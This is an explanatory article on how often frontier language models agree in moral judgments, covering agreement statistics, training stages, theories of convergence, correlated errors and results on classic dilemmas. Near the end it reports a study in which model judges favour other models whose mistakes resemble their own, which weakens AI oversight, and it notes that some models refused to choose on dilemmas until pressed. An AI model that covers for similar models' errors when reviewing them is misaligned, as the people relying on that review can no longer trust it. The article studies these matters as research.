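# How far frontier language models agree in moral decisions, and why

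## How models are trained and how moral agreement is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. People ask these models about family quarrels and medical decisions, and businesses give them tasks that can affect people's interests. Researchers have therefore started to compare the models' moral answers and have often found that models from rival companies agree.

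The trolley problem shows how such a comparison works. A runaway trolley is heading towards five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In a second version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put both cases to five models available in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. All five models judged it permissible to pull the lever. Four judged it impermissible to push the stranger, while Gemini 3 Flash allowed it on the grounds that five lives outweigh one.

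Five models make ten pairs. All ten pairs give the same answer in the lever case, and six do in the footbridge case. Whether that is high or low agreement depends on what the researcher compares and how often the models would have matched by chance.

### Two ethical theories and five foundations

The split over the footbridge follows an old division in ethics. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In its simplest form, it treats the lever and the push alike, since each sacrifices one life to save five. Deontologists judge acts by duties, rights and rules, whatever the outcome. They can permit pulling the lever, because the one worker's death is a side effect of steering the trolley away from the five, but forbid the push, because it uses the stranger's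 body as a means to stop the trolley.

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) found in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* that models switched between the two kinds of reasoning from one dilemma to the next, so these terms describe individual arguments better than they describe models.

Moral foundations theory is a psychological theory of what people treat as moral matters, not of which acts are right. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set it out in 2004, and the version researchers commonly apply to language models has five foundations. Care is sensitivity to suffering, together with kindness and protection. Fairness covers reciprocity, justice, rights and proportion. Loyalty is commitment to one's group, and authority is respect for legitimate leadership, duty and tradition. Purity covers disgust at contamination and ideals of an elevated life. Psychologists often call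 care and fairness "individualising" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they tie people to groups. Researchers can ask each model to rank the five foundations and then compare the rankings.

### Four levels of agreement

A verdict is the option a model chooses or the judgment it gives, such as "permissible" or "wrong". Verdicts are the easiest to compare, and most studies start with them.

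When a model cannot serve two values or interests at once, the one it favours is its moral priority. Researchers either infer priorities from a long series of choices or ask the model for a ranking, but the ranking may not predict the choices well. In the study by Neuman and colleagues, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 ranked the five moral foundations in the same order: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity. In a dilemma about a lifeboat with nine people and room for eight, however, GPT-5 left behind an elderly grandmother and DeepSeek a talented artist. Both justified the choice by what the occupants could contribute to survival. Older models show a similar gap between stated values and judgments. According to MINT's research overview *Language Model Moral Competence*, Nunes and colleagues (2024) found that the abstract values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed accounted for at most 10% of the variation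 in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% in people.

A stated reason is the reason a model gives for its verdict. It may not be what caused the verdict, since a model can produce a fluent justification for almost anything. Models can also choose the same label for their reasoning but give different reasons. Madur had each of five models pick an ethical framework from a list of six, and all five picked "utilitarian" for the trolley case with the lever. GPT-5.5 added a deontological consideration, that the worker on the side track was not being used as a means, as happens in other trolley cases. Gemini's explanation mentioned only the number of lives. A study that recorded only the labels would have counted these answers as complete agreement.

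Conduct is what a model does when somebody asks it to act. Two models might both rate misleading a customer as wrong, but when asked to draft a misleading letter, one might write it while the other offers an honest version. Conduct depends on things that a bare verdict does not involve, such as the deploying business's instructions and the developer's rules for refusing requests.

Researchers have to turn text into data at every level, and their choices affect the result. Models select their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Madur asked each question three times and used the majority answer. Depending on the model and its settings, the yes-or-no verdict varied on up to seven of the 100 scenarios. Refusals are harder to handle. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in both trolley cases when Neuman and colleagues tested it. Measured agreement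 is lower if researchers count refusals as a third kind of answer than if they drop them.

### Agreement beyond luck

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two models give the same verdict. It misleads when one answer is much commoner than the other. Suppose two models each judge 100 acts, each calls 80 of them wrong, and their verdicts match on 80:

| | Model B: wrong | Model B: not wrong | Total |
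|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A: wrong** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Model A: not wrong** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

An agreement of 80% between two models can be only 12 percentage points above chance. If each model independently called acts wrong at random 80% of the time, both would say "wrong" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and "not wrong" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree in 68% of cases by chance.

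Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by luck,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

The models achieved 12 of the 32 percentage points of agreement possible above chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Statisticians don't agree on how high kappa must be to count as adequate agreement.

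Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the two models had each called 50 acts wrong and still matched on 80, expected agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Models that rarely differ can therefore have a low kappa on a test of mostly obvious wrongs, and kappas from tests with different mixes of cases are hard to compare.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa can handle more. Fleiss' kappa takes the share of pairs that match on each case (six in ten for the footbridge), averages it over all the cases, and corrects for chance agreement using the group's pooled answer rates. Suppose that, of 100 acts, model A calls 90 wrong, model B calls 70 wrong, and they match on 80. Cohen's formula uses each model's own rate, so expected agreement is 0.66 and kappa is 0.41. Fleiss' formula uses the average rate of 80%, so expected agreement is 0.68 and kappa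 is 0.375. Fleiss' kappa is lower here because Cohen's formula partly adjusts for one model being stricter than the other.

Agreement between human judges provides a comparison for agreement between models, and it can vary widely with the question asked. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas. On one set of decisions about which action was preferable, two of them agreed 65% of the time, but kappa was only 0.30 because chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement. All three agreed much more closely on what would benefit the person described in the dilemma, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92.

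Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement: α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled together. In the table above, D_o is 0.20 and D_e is 0.3216, so alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. They differ slightly because alpha corrects for the limited number of cases. Alpha works for any number of raters and with missing answers, which helps when a model refuses to answer. It can also count adjacent ratings on a five-point scale as a smaller disagreement than opposite ones.

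Researchers sometimes compute alpha separately for contested cases, those on which the models in a study split, which limits how high alpha can be. With five models and a yes-or-no verdict, the mildest possible split is four to one, which leaves four of the ten pairs in disagreement. Even if every contested case split that way, alpha could not rise above about 0.2. Madur's alpha of 0.08 on 21 contested scenarios is close to 0, the value expected by chance, but the highest it could have been is about 0.2.

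None of these statistics can show whether two models worked out the same answer independently or learned it from the same books. Finding out requires knowing how companies make the models.

### Pre-training and the base model

Training begins with pre-training, the largest stage. The developer gathers a vast body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

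The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given the trolley problem, it might continue with a philosophy lecture, a set of exam questions or an argument on an internet forum. Its training text contains a wide range of moral arguments, almost certainly including the trolley problem and the usual answers to it.

Companies' training data probably overlaps a good deal at this stage. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text and name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Both companies also run their own web crawlers and use private datasets, user data and synthetic data, which is text that other models have generated. Anthropic also uses text from physical sources it has acquired. Google's *Public Summary of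 Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes web documents and code but doesn't name any public dataset.

The European Union's AI Act requires these documents, but they give little detail. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reviewed the first batch in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, and none listed the websites it had crawled. By December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had located 80 summaries and counted 46 as missing. It gave the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness. The size figures are also uninformative. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the top band has no upper limit, so GPT-5.5 shares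 it with an open model of only three billion parameters. It is well documented that the companies draw on the same kinds of source, but any estimate of how much of the actual text overlaps is an inference.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant with particular habits and values. The frontier companies describe it only in outline, so the clearest view comes from Olmo, a family of models whose weights, training data and intermediate versions are public. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the order of training: pre-training, two shorter stages that finish the base model, then supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

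In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, each made up of a request and a good reply. The calculations are similar to those in pre-training. Small features of the examples can become habits. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers of an earlier Olmo model filtered out some machine-generated examples after noticing that mentions of a date cutoff went together with replies that opened "As an AI language model". A model could pick up a moral habit in the same way, such as setting out both sides before answering. Companies use the same technique, but each chooses its own examples.

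Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two replies to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then rewards the assistant for replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation does not need the second model. It makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against the model's starting point to limit how far the model drifts. The datasets are tiny compared with those used in pre-training. *GAW-PO* (2026) used about 209,000 English pairs of at most 2,048 tokens each, or no more than 430 million tokens in total. These pairs were four fifths of the preference data for one Olmo 3 model.

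Companies can differ most in what goes into the comparisons. If raters prefer the reply that refuses to push the stranger, training favours that reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company uses crowd workers to select preferred responses, and OpenAI reports that it and its vendors create data with experienced professionals. Neither document includes the instructions those people received. Many developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. This method suits mathematics and code, but nobody has a program that can check answers to the footbridge dilemma.

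Some developers also train models from written principles. Anthropic calls its method Constitutional AI. In the version it published in 2022, a model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten replies. A model then judges which of two replies fits the principles better, and these judgments replace some human comparisons. The principles belong to a model specification, the developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Companies have different specifications and use them differently in training.

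Madur sorts the companies by training method: Constitutional AI and human feedback for Claude, human feedback for GPT-5.5, AI feedback for Gemini, and verifiable rewards for DeepSeek. These categories are rough. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists human-preference data, and two companies that both use human feedback may have given their raters quite different instructions.

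## What shared data and architecture would predict

Models from different companies could agree because they learned from the same text, because capable models tend to become similar, or because the companies turned them into similar assistants. Each explanation predicts different patterns in which models agree, on which cases, and at what stage of training.

### Possible causes of agreement

The simplest explanation is overlapping training data. Two models that learn to predict much the same text should pick up the same moral opinions in roughly the same proportions. Their base models should therefore agree before either company has tried to give its model good values. Agreement should also be strongest on cases that people have discussed at length. Neuman and colleagues found that the models they tested routinely recognised the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must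 decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife, and went through the familiar controversies before choosing. A newly invented case should produce less agreement, unless it closely resembles an old one.

There is some evidence that models take their moral associations from the training corpus. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained simple detectors, called probes, to find six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) in the internal activity of open-weight models. The relationships among the foundations reflected the statistics of the text. They showed no sign of the division into individualising and binding foundations, although the test was too weak to rule it out. A shared corpus can also give models a shared slant. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that mostly English training text skews models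 towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

A second explanation is that models' representations converge. A representation is the set of numbers a model computes internally for an input, such as a sentence or a picture. There may be only a few good ways to represent the same information, so capable models may end up with similar representations even if they learned from different data. If these similar representations also shape the models' moral judgments, agreement should rise with capability.

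Agreement could also come from shared post-training material. Companies may write similar guidelines, buy data from the same suppliers or train on text that other companies' models generated. If so, base models should agree little, and agreement should appear only after post-training. In *RoPoLL* (2026), thirteen models scored replies from three datasets. The average correlation between models was 0.71 on the dataset whose reference labels came from GPT-4, and 0.49 on the two that people had labelled. The paper suggests that models trained on similar scoring guides come to give similar scores. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

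All of these conflict with the view that a base model has no single moral outlook to pass on. The philosopher Seth Lazar describes this theory in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* It holds that a base model is a kind of superposition of billions of possible personas, or fairly consistent sets of behaviours and preferences, and that post-training brings one of them forward. If this is right, a base model has no single view on euthanasia, for example, and developers should be able to draw quite different moral priorities out of the same base model. Their models could still agree if the developers all wanted the same sort of careful, polite assistant.

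| Explanation | Base models | After post-training | Strongest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping corpora | Already lean the same way | Still agree, unless post-training overrides it | On much-discussed cases |
| Convergent representations | Agree more as capability rises | Agree more as capability rises | Between the most capable models, even with different data |
| Shared post-training material | Agree little | Agree | Between models with the same guidelines, suppliers or synthetic text |
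| Selection of one persona | Each can produce many outlooks | Depends on the persona selected | Between models whose developers wanted similar assistants |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they are hard to separate by comparing commercial models, because the more capable models have usually had both more data and more post-training. Web pages also now contain many replies written by AI assistants, so a base model can pick up an assistant's habits before its own post-training begins, which makes the effects of the two stages harder to distinguish. The cleanest experiments change one thing at a time, for example by post-training the same base model in two different ways.

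### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergent representations. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, text and images are the shadows, and a sufficiently capable network is supposed to infer the world that produced them.

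To compare two networks, the researchers listed the items that each network places closest to a given item and calculated what share the two lists had in common. The average over all items is a score from 0 to 1. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. The researchers also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

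Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And training favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger models.

The effect was modest from the start, with the match between language and vision models reaching only about 0.16, and later work has reduced it further. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks score higher by chance on many measures. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the best match among them. To correct for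 this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and measured the score that the mismatched data produced. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

The link with capability is also in doubt. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that it appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that language and vision models match less closely when compared on more data, and that among recent language models, the match with vision models no longer keeps improving as reasoning test scores rise.

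Other critics accept the similarity but question what it means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models share structure but rejects the idea that they are converging on an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

Even the original hypothesis would have few implications for ethics. Huh and colleagues point out that a picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that networks with access to different information need not converge. They add that researchers often set out to build systems that reason like people, which could make models alike whatever reality is like. Models with similar representations could also reach different verdicts: two models might both place euthanasia close to suicide and to mercy,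 and still give different answers about whether it is permissible. Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, not to lose them. In ethics, that would mean representing what people have written about morality more accurately, which may not make the models more accurate about morality itself.

### Shared mistakes and similar writing outside ethics

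Similarity between models is easier to study when questions have known answers. Two good models will both get most questions right, so the interesting cases are those they get wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The first leaderboard had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and the second had 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met might well choose the same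 one.

The study also found that, on the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. This is consistent with models converging as they become more capable, but also with the best models having learned from the most similar data.

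Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Their measure works like kappa but sets the chance level from the two models' accuracy, so that accurate models do not count as similar merely because both are usually right. It also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training, so pre-training may not be the only cause. Models with an unusual architecture, Mamba, did not clearly break the pattern.

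Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 models from nine families, the average correlation between two models' errors on a mixed set of questions was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Switching to another company's model therefore made errors only slightly more independent.

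Lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used probes to read from 15 open-weight models whether they treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Chance accounted for about half of the false claims that both models accepted, because two models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated.

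Forecasts are closer to moral judgments in one respect, because nobody can look up the answer when making them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Similarity is harder to measure in open-ended writing, which has no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers converted the replies into vectors and scored their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone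 cases. The researchers could not establish the cause, but they suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic text.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures have no suitable baseline. Replies to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but replies to the same request share a topic, a format and some vocabulary. Even pairs of replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some of the effect remained, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Models can also be very repetitive on a particular request. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 604 of the 750 replies compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of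 the twelve topics they tried. Neither team collected human replies for comparison, so it is still unknown whether models are more alike than people would be on the same requests.

Studies of moral agreement need a baseline. If five models all condemn a cruel prank, they may agree because the prank is clearly wrong rather than because the models are alike, since five strangers would probably have condemned it too.

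### From agreement to moral truth

When separate laboratories get the same result, scientists usually become more confident in it. Someone might reason about models in the same way:

1. Models from different companies give the same verdict on a moral question.
2. They reached it independently.
3. Each model is more likely than not to judge such questions correctly.
4. When reliable judges independently agree, the best explanation is usually that they are right.
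5. So the verdict is probably true.

The argument assumes that moral questions have correct answers. Some philosophers deny this, so they would reject premise 3. Even those who accept it need a reason to think models tend to answer correctly. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, which underlies premise 4, the majority of a group of independent judges is more accurate than each judge if each is usually right, and less accurate if each is usually wrong. For example, if nine such judges are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right 73% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time.

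The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Judges are independent in the relevant sense if, once the correct answer is fixed, learning that one judge made a mistake doesn't change the probability that another made it too. Suppose that five models are each right 80% of the time, that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and that all five say "yes". The odds that they are right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, if they are independent, but only 4 to 1 if they are copies of one another.

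Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine unanimous independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

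The models' moral judgments are probably also not independent of one another, because the models have learned from overlapping text, some of it generated by other models, and their developers want broadly similar products. Any of these could make the models agree, whether or not their verdict is correct.

Models that learn from a shared source can still be right if the source is reliable. They agree that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen because they learned it from the same textbooks, and the textbooks are correct. But the argument from agreement then rests on the reliability of the source, and a fifth model trained on it adds hardly anything to the first. People can check chemistry textbooks against experiments, but there is no agreed way to check what the corpus says about ethics, and its reliability is part of what the argument was supposed to show.

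Copying would be a poor explanation for agreement if models trained on very different text reached the same verdict, or if models converged on a view that was rare in their training text and that no developer had rewarded. Lazar wonders why models learn good moral reasoning at all when their training data contains so much that is bad. He also asks, without answering, whether convergence between models trained in different ways implies anything about what grounds moral concepts. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) found a shared core in many models' moral reasoning, but warns against treating their coherent answers as evidence of a universal moral faculty.

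### The effective number of judges

When errors are correlated, a simple formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. Suppose that *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For a panel of independent judges, it would be σ² divided by the number of judges. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

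n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps. Fifty would count as about 1.6, and no number of them could count as more than 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. The three forecasting models, with a correlation of 0.77, count as about 1.2.

Kohli applied this formula to the nine models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they counted as 2.2 independent judges. On two other sets of sentences, the models counted as 2.4 and 2.5. The corresponding figures for people were between 4.0 and 5.8, so human judges are not fully independent either.

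The effective number depends on what the panel is used for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kind of task. When they counted only right and wrong answers, the panel was worth about two judges. Judged by how well it reproduced the spread of opinion among people, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. When they measured how varied the models' departures from human opinion were, the effective number was 4.2 to 6.5.

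An average correlation can also hide how often all the models fail at once. Chen shows that this rate can differ between two panels even when the correlations between every pair of models are identical. On a test of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in his largest group failed the same 17, or 5.2%, while an estimate based on the average correlation between pairs was 2.1%. If models share blind spots of this kind on moral questions, the formula would underestimate how common they are.

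There is a more basic obstacle to using the formula in ethics. It needs the correlation between errors, and agreement is not a measure of that. Take two pairs of models that each answer 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong | Agreement | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model right on 90 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 |
| Each model right on 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |

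Both pairs agree on 80 questions, and if every model says "yes" half the time, both pairs have a kappa of 0.60. But the models in the first pair never make the same mistake, while those in the second do on 40 questions. Telling the pairs apart requires knowing the correct answers, so putting a kappa from a study of moral dilemmas into the formula would give a meaningless number.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. The same test could work for moral claims, by asking separately whether an act is permissible and whether it is wrong. It would catch models that contradict themselves, but would miss two models that consistently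 held the same mistaken view.

### Uniform judgment across institutions

Whatever its cause, agreement has practical effects when many institutions rely on similar models. Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. The main worry is that if one institution treats a person unfairly, the others will too.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with hiring. Language models rated real résumés against job descriptions, and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, but using different models didn't give them 20 independent chances. The share without an interview was even higher when every firm used the same model.

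Uniform moral judgments could have the same effect. If hospitals, insurers and benefits offices all used models that gave too little weight to one kind of interest, the people affected couldn't get a fairer decision by going elsewhere. Human officials also make mistakes, but different officials tend to make different ones, which is why a second opinion is useful. Uniformity could also narrow public debate if millions of people took moral advice from models that leaned the same way.

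Uniform judgments also have advantages. People usually want like cases treated alike, and it seems unfair for a decision to depend on which office handles it. Uniform judgments are easier to plan around, and may be easier to correct, since testers who find a fault in one model know what to look for in the others.

The hiring simulation also gives this side some support. When firms had a fixed number of jobs to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to be hired as one who sent a single application, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The firms did worse, however, because the best applicants were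 less likely to be hired than when firms used a mixture of models.

The benefits of uniformity depend on models being predictable, and agreement alone does not ensure that. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* notes that models are highly sensitive to context and wording. Two models could agree on a standard set of dilemmas and both change their answers when someone rephrases them.

The dangers depend largely on whether anyone can catch a shared mistake. An institution might have a second model review the first one's decisions. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of other models' answers and found that all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. A human reviewer, or a model with demonstrably different errors, would be a better check.

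## Verdicts on classic moral dilemmas

Dilemmas from philosophy textbooks are convenient for comparing models because they are short and force a choice. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, Gemini, Mistral 7B and Perplexity, an AI search service. It was a forerunner of the same researchers' study of eight models. The models often first replied that they had no personal views or that the question had no right answer, so the researchers pressed them to choose.

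All six models judged that Heinz should steal the drug. Five chose to pull the lever in the trolley problem, and four refused to push the man off the footbridge. Gemini chose to push him, and Mistral declined to choose in either trolley case. All six ranked care and fairness as the two most important moral foundations, though Gemini and Mistral put fairness first.

The models disagreed about which of nine people to leave behind in the lifeboat dilemma. Llama, Perplexity and Gemini chose the artist, GPT-4o and Mistral chose the grandmother, and Claude chose the sailor. Only four of the 15 pairs of models made the same choice, though random picks would have produced just one or two matching pairs on average. The models also differed when asked for an amount, which, like a choice among nine people, leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question. Told to split $100 with someone who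 could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, they offered between $25 and $57.

The unanimous verdict on Heinz is partly due to the wording. In the version the models read, doctors say the drug will save his wife, and the druggist charges ten times what it costs him and won't let Heinz pay later. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that these details favour the theft. The six models were not fully separate either, because Perplexity's service also drew on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.

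Neuman and colleagues assume that all the models learned from "basically the same massive corpus" and expect any differences to come from post-training. Their study cannot test this because they had access only to finished assistants and could not see what any model would have answered before post-training. The companies may also differ in their data and architecture. The assumption fits every possible result, since any agreement can be attributed to the shared corpus and any disagreement to post-training. But the models could equally have agreed because their developers trained them to be similar assistants.

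The evidence for a shared corpus was also weak. The study's breakdown of ChatGPT's training data adds up to 370 billion tokens, but the study also cites an estimate of 13 trillion in total.

### Unanimous and contested cases

Madur's comparison of five models from April 2026 is larger and more recent. Its 100 scenarios include 15 trolley-style cases, 25 cases built around the five moral foundations, and 10 current controversies, such as predictive policing. The other 50 scenarios come from 20 cases. Ten of these appear in two wordings each, and ten appear in three versions that change a detail such as a person's age, race or occupation. The test therefore contains about 70 separate cases.

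Each model answered every scenario with its reasoning mode off and again with it on. In reasoning mode, a model generates intermediate steps before answering. Krippendorff's alpha for the yes-or-no verdicts was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. About 90% of verdict pairs matched.

Without reasoning, the five models all gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios, far more than the six or so expected if each had chosen between two verdicts at random. It is less clear whether they agree more than people would, because Madur did not collect human answers.

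Madur then calculated alpha separately for the two groups. It was necessarily 1.00 for the 79 scenarios, because that group included only scenarios on which all five models agreed. For the 21 contested scenarios, alpha was 0.08.

Five models can split only four to one or three to two. In a four-to-one split, as in the footbridge case, six of the ten pairs of models agree. In a three-to-two split, four of the ten pairs agree, three within the majority and one within the minority.

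The models agreed in an average of 5.4 pairs per scenario across the 21 scenarios, so 15 scenarios must have split four to one and six must have split three to two ((15 × 6 + 6 × 4) / 21 = 5.4). In most of the splits, a single model disagreed with the other four, although Madur describes them as more than single outliers.

An alpha of 0.08 reflects more agreement than it seems to, because alpha cannot exceed about 0.2 on such cases. If the models tossed coins and a researcher kept only the scenarios on which they split, the average would be about 4.7 matching pairs and alpha would be about −0.06. The real models agreed somewhat more than that on the cases that divided them most.

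Madur published the individual votes for 13 of the 21 contested scenarios. Nine of these split four to one, and each of the five models was the lone dissenter at least once, so the disagreement does not come from a single model. DeepSeek, for example, was the only model to judge consensual cannibalism impermissible.

In the four scenarios that split the models three to two, Claude and GPT-5.5 were always on one side, DeepSeek and Qwen were on the other, and Gemini's verdict decided the majority. The three American models permitted desecrating a flag and selling body parts, while the two Chinese models did not. In the other two scenarios, both trolley-style cases, Gemini sided with the Chinese models. Four scenarios are too few to establish a national difference, but similar scenarios would be a reasonable place to look for one.

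The models disagreed most often in the parts of the test closest to the philosophical literature. They split on 5 of the 15 trolley-style cases and 8 of the 25 moral foundations cases, but on only 8 of the other 60 scenarios. Madur names ticking-bomb torture, gene editing and autonomous weapons among the disputed subjects, yet none of them appears in the list of contested scenarios. The only current controversy on that list is the choice between AI safety and a race to build more capable systems.

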